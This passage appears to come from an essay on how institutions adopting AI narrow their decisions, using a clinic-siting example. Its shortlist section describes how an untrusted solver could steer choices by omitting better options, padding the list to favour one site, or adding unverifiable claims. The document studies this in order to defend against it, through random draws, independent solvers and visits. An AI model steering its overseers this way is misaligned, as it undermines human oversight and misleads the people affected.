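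Decisions that an institution no longer takes up are harder to find because they leave no file to sample. To detect them, it can count the matters people raise as well as those it decides. Suppose the authority settled 40 matters in the year before it adopted AI, 22 about buildings and supplies and 18 about outreach and complaints. The next year it settled 60, 54 about buildings and supplies and only 6 about outreach and complaints. If people raised outreach and complaints as often as before, the authority has probably begun to avoid them. If nobody raises them any more, the count can't show whether the problems went away or people gave up, so someone should ask long-serving staff what the authority used to decide.

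### Listing objectives before options

An institution can prevent some narrowing by settling what it wants before it asks for answers. Ralph Keeney, who studied forgotten objectives with Bond and Carlson, calls this value-focused thinking. People often begin with the available options and ask which is best. Keeney advises them to begin with what they care about, and to use that list both to judge options and to think of new ones. The health authority might proceed as follows:

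1. The official, the nurse, a transport planner and several residents each write a list of objectives, separately and before anyone consults the AI system.
2. Somebody combines the lists, adds broad categories as prompts, and sends the result back for additions.
3. The board marks which objectives have a check.
4. For each of the others, the board either names a person who will judge it or minutes that it is setting the objective aside.

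The official writes her request only after that. The fourth step does the most to prevent narrowing, because the board can then drop an objective only by deciding to. The objective of residents' trust would go to the nurse instead of being lost.

The evidence supports the early steps better than the procedure as a whole. Prompts helped participants list more objectives in Bond, Carlson and Keeney's later experiments, but those experiments did not show that longer lists lead to better choices. A board that has to assign every objective on a long list may also start approving the assignments without much thought, and Keeney's twelve software executives produced 39 objectives between them.

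People also discover objectives by looking at options. Hardly anyone would list "not in a police barracks" until somebody proposed a police barracks. The board should therefore reopen its list once, when the first candidates arrive. Keeney's full method then adds measures and trade-offs for the objectives. An institution should treat that step as optional, because people may object to having a stated objective traded, as the Yavapai did.

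### Thresholds and written reasons

When a solver maximises a score, every extra point on cost and travel time counts, however little anyone needs it. A threshold only asks that a site be good enough, which leaves people free to choose among the passing sites for other reasons. With the four clinic sites, the result depends on where the board sets it:

| Minimum score for cost and travel time | Sites that pass | Passing site that residents would use most | Sum of both scores |
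|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | D | D | 9.5 |
| 8 | A, D | A | 11 |
| 6 | A, B, D | B | 14 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | C | 13 |

A strict threshold is little better than maximising. A loose one also leads to a slightly worse choice if people then look only at expected use, because they pick C, whose slightly higher use doesn't justify the extra expense. If they weigh use against expense, they still pick B. The board has to set the threshold before it knows the sites, or somebody will adjust it to let a favourite through.

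The four-hour limit in English hospitals was also a threshold, but it left managers little freedom because many departments struggled to meet it and put their effort into passing. Thresholds relieve the pressure on other considerations only where passing is fairly easy. They also fail if the solver returns only the cheapest site that passes, since that is maximising again.

An official can also keep unscored considerations in a decision by giving written reasons. For each consideration, she writes which option it favors and how much it matters. If she can't quantify it, she can state how large it would have to be to change the choice, as in a break-even analysis. For example, if site A leads site B by two points on cost and travel time, she has to say whether the greater use B would get is worth more than two points.

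The requirement should apply whether or not she follows the AI system's recommendation, and regardless of the system's confidence level. Otherwise agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing, as it would have been under the early version of California's bail bill.

Officials under pressure will fill such forms with stock phrases, which a language model can now write for free. A subtler problem, on Nguyen's argument, is that an expert who must give reasons may begin to act only on those that outsiders can assess. The form should therefore accept an entry like "I have worked there for twenty years and don't think people will come." The board can't verify this when it decides, but a few years later it can compare such entries with attendance and learn whose judgment deserves weight.

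### How a solver can steer a shortlist

These remedies can be combined in a verified shortlist. The solver searches for options, a check removes those that fail, and people choose among the rest on the full criterion. This leaves the judging to people when the solver is untrusted, but the solver still determines which options they can consider.

Suppose the system searches the district and returns three sites, including a new one, E, above a bar:

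| Site | Cost and travel time (checked) | Expected use (the nurse's judgment) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| E | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The nurse compares the listed options honestly on everything that matters and chooses A. Every checked figure is correct, and nobody has told her to ignore trust, but the list leaves out B, which has a sum of 14.

The system may have returned the three sites with the highest checkable scores, leaving out B, which came fourth with 7. A system working for the owner of plot A could have produced the same list by choosing worse sites to appear alongside A. The authority can't tell from the list which happened. Checking each site shows that it passes, but doesn't rule out that the solver omitted a better one. Philipp's certificates can support the claim that nothing better was omitted when the whole problem is formal, but nobody can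 write one for the claim that no other site would attract more residents.

The other difficulty is that the nurse may not know every site on the list. She can judge A, D and E because she has worked nearby. If the list also includes a site in a valley she has never visited, the solver might add a note that people there get on well with health workers. If she believes the note, the authority is trusting the solver on the question where it had most reason not to. If she ignores it, she has only cost and travel time to go on, and she may choose by those or reject the site because she doesn't know it. Checking was supposed to let the authority use the solver without trusting it, but the authority has to trust it again when the nurse's judgment depends on the solver's unverified claims.

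### Three safeguards, tried on the clinic

The authority can draw plots at random from the public land register and keep those that pass the check. The solver then has no control over which plots appear. If one passing plot in five is one that residents would use, ten passing plots have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one. If one plot in twenty passes, the authority has to check about 200 to get ten, but looking up a price and a travel time takes little work.

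Random draws also limit the damage when nobody reviews the result. Suppose 200 sites pass and four are places residents would never enter. A single random draw has a 2 per cent chance of picking one of the four, whereas a system that maximises the checkable score could pick one every time. AI researchers call a system that draws at random from the best-scoring options a quantiliser.

The drawback is that the institution gives up much of the solver's search. If only one in a hundred passing sites is good, ten random draws have a less than 10 per cent chance of including a good one. It makes more sense to give the nurse five sites the solver recommends and five random ones, without showing which are which. If, over many such decisions, people choose the random sites about as often as the recommended ones, the solver's ranking adds little by the full criterion.

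None of this works unless the institution has a list of options to draw from. No list of possible vaccination campaigns exists, so if an AI system designs a campaign, nobody can draw alternatives to it at random.

**Independent solvers.** If three systems each have a 30 per cent chance of leaving B off their lists, and they fail independently, all three will omit it only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if they all rank sites by cost and travel time, they will omit it together, and the second and third systems add nothing. *Atria Dawn* describes the same risk in research, where more agents can mean more attempts without much wider exploration.

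A second solver is more useful for challenging the first one's claims. The authority could ask it to find a document that contradicts the note about the valley, such as a newspaper report of residents turning a vaccination team away. The nurse can read the report without trusting the system that found it. But if the second solver finds nothing, she still doesn't know whether people would come.

The authority can gather evidence by sending someone to the valley. Who goes matters as much as what they ask, since people who distrust officials may talk more freely to a midwife or a teacher. If each visit takes two days, ten sites would take twenty days, but a thousand would take one person about nine working years. Visits are therefore practical only for a shortlist, and the authority must first protect the selection of sites from steering.

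Together, the random draws and the visits work fairly well for the clinic. A site like B probably reaches the list, and the nurse has some basis for judging places she doesn't know. The authority relies on the solver only for sites and figures it can check, though it does have to rely on the nurse and the people who made the visits.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or significantly affects them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: explicit consent, the needs of a contract, and authorisation by law.

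*Rights of the data subject*, the GDPR chapter that contains Article 22, requires an organisation that relies on consent or a contract to offer safeguards. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The right to express a view matters most for narrowing, because a rejected applicant can mention information the system never collected, and somebody has to receive it.

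But the protection Article 22 offers depends largely on how much a human must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The right also concerns decisions about individuals, so it would probably not apply to choosing a site for a clinic, which affects thousands of residents but is not a decision about any one of them.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed altering it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, found that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped that change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). It must still negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not adopted a position when The Paypers'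 *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) appeared. The original article applies until they agree on a new text.

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those for recruitment and remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do. Among other things, they must be able to:

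- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard its output

These duties do not apply yet. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product-safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

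Article 14 mainly guards against over-reliance on AI output. An overseer who doubts the ranking of clinic sites can still meet the article's requirements by checking every figure, finding it correct and approving the list. She could disregard the output, but that power would help only if she noticed that the ranking left out trust. A system for siting clinics would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

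The provision has weaknesses even against over-trust. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on the companies that provide AI systems, and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also questions how well courts and regulators can enforce a duty to enable awareness of the bias. These criticisms seem justified. A reviewer who has to review three times as many cases as last year will approve many of them too quickly, however well a provider has warned her about automation bias.

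### Whether human review works

Laws that require human review of an AI system's answers rest on the assumption that the reviewer can tell when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested a common aid to such review, which highlights the words that most influenced the AI's prediction. About half of the participants saw the predictions with highlights, and the rest saw only the predictions. The researchers analyzed 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong, and measured how hard each one was by how much people disagreed about it when they worked alone.

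On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted the AI's wrong predictions less often than people who did not. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared for the hardest, where the highlights may even have led people to accept wrong predictions more often. The researchers suggest that someone who is unsure of the answer has nothing to compare the highlights with. Participants reported considering the AI about as much on hard biographies as on easy ones, so they seem not to have noticed that they were relying on it more.

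The experiment ran in 2023 with a simple AI model, tested only one task, and paid a penny for each correct answer. When the researchers grouped the biographies by difficulty, they found no reliable difference in how far the AI swayed participants with and without highlights. The overall trend is credible, but the result for the hardest cases is uncertain.

An earlier experiment with mazes, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, found that explanations did help with harder problems when they made the AI's answer easy to check. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Even a complicated maze has a clear solution, and a person can check a proposed route by tracing it. An ambiguous biography has several plausible answers, and highlighting doesn't show which is right. Estimating how much a clinic will be used is more like the biography task.

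This suggests that human review works best when the reviewer could have made the decision herself. The nurse can reject a confident claim about the barracks because she already has a view of it, while an official who has never been there can't, even with full legal power to override the system. An institution that wants meaningful review therefore has to keep employing people who make such decisions without AI often enough to stay good at them. That is expensive, and budget officers may well ask why they should keep paying the nurse if the system ranks the sites.

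Asking AI to do less may also help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system could supply information that experts in the field already use, or help people explore several hypotheses, without recommending an answer. The health authority's system could collect bus timetables, old complaints and each building's history, and the nurse could form her own view before she sees any ranking.

### Bias and inconsistency

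Any remedy that gives people more room to judge also gives them more room to be unfair or erratic. Human discretion often has a poor record. American advisers in Vietnam were prejudiced about villagers, many bail judges overrode recommendations in ways that widened racial disparities, and formulas usually predict at least as well as experts.

People may not be better than AI at representing someone else's values. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people trained an AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them in case they became too ill to decide. Across five scenarios, the agent agreed with the participants 86.7 per cent of the time. Research cited in the paper found that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. The two figures come from different tests, and the participants had just told the agent what they wanted,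 so the comparison doesn't show that the agent is the better proxy. But the error rate among human proxies does show that letting a person decide is not a safe default. One role the participants imagined was an agent whose decisions a person would have to approve.

The objection is weaker against discretion that an institution limits and measures. A formula can still supply predictions, such as the chance that a defendant will miss court, while people judge how much each outcome matters. Two people can judge the same case separately before discussing it, which shows how consistent their judgments are. The authority can also check whether the nurse's scores are higher for one ethnic group's neighbourhoods, or for land that belongs to her relatives.

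The board can then work out whether the nurse's judgment is reliable enough for a particular choice. Suppose site A leads site B by two points on cost and travel time, but she rates B five points higher on expected use. If both scores count equally, B is the better site unless she has overstated its advantage in use by more than three points. If a second nurse scores the sites separately and their estimates of that advantage differ by one point, B is a fairly safe choice. If they differ by six, the expected-use scores add little, and the board could reasonably choose on cost and travel time alone, provided it records why.
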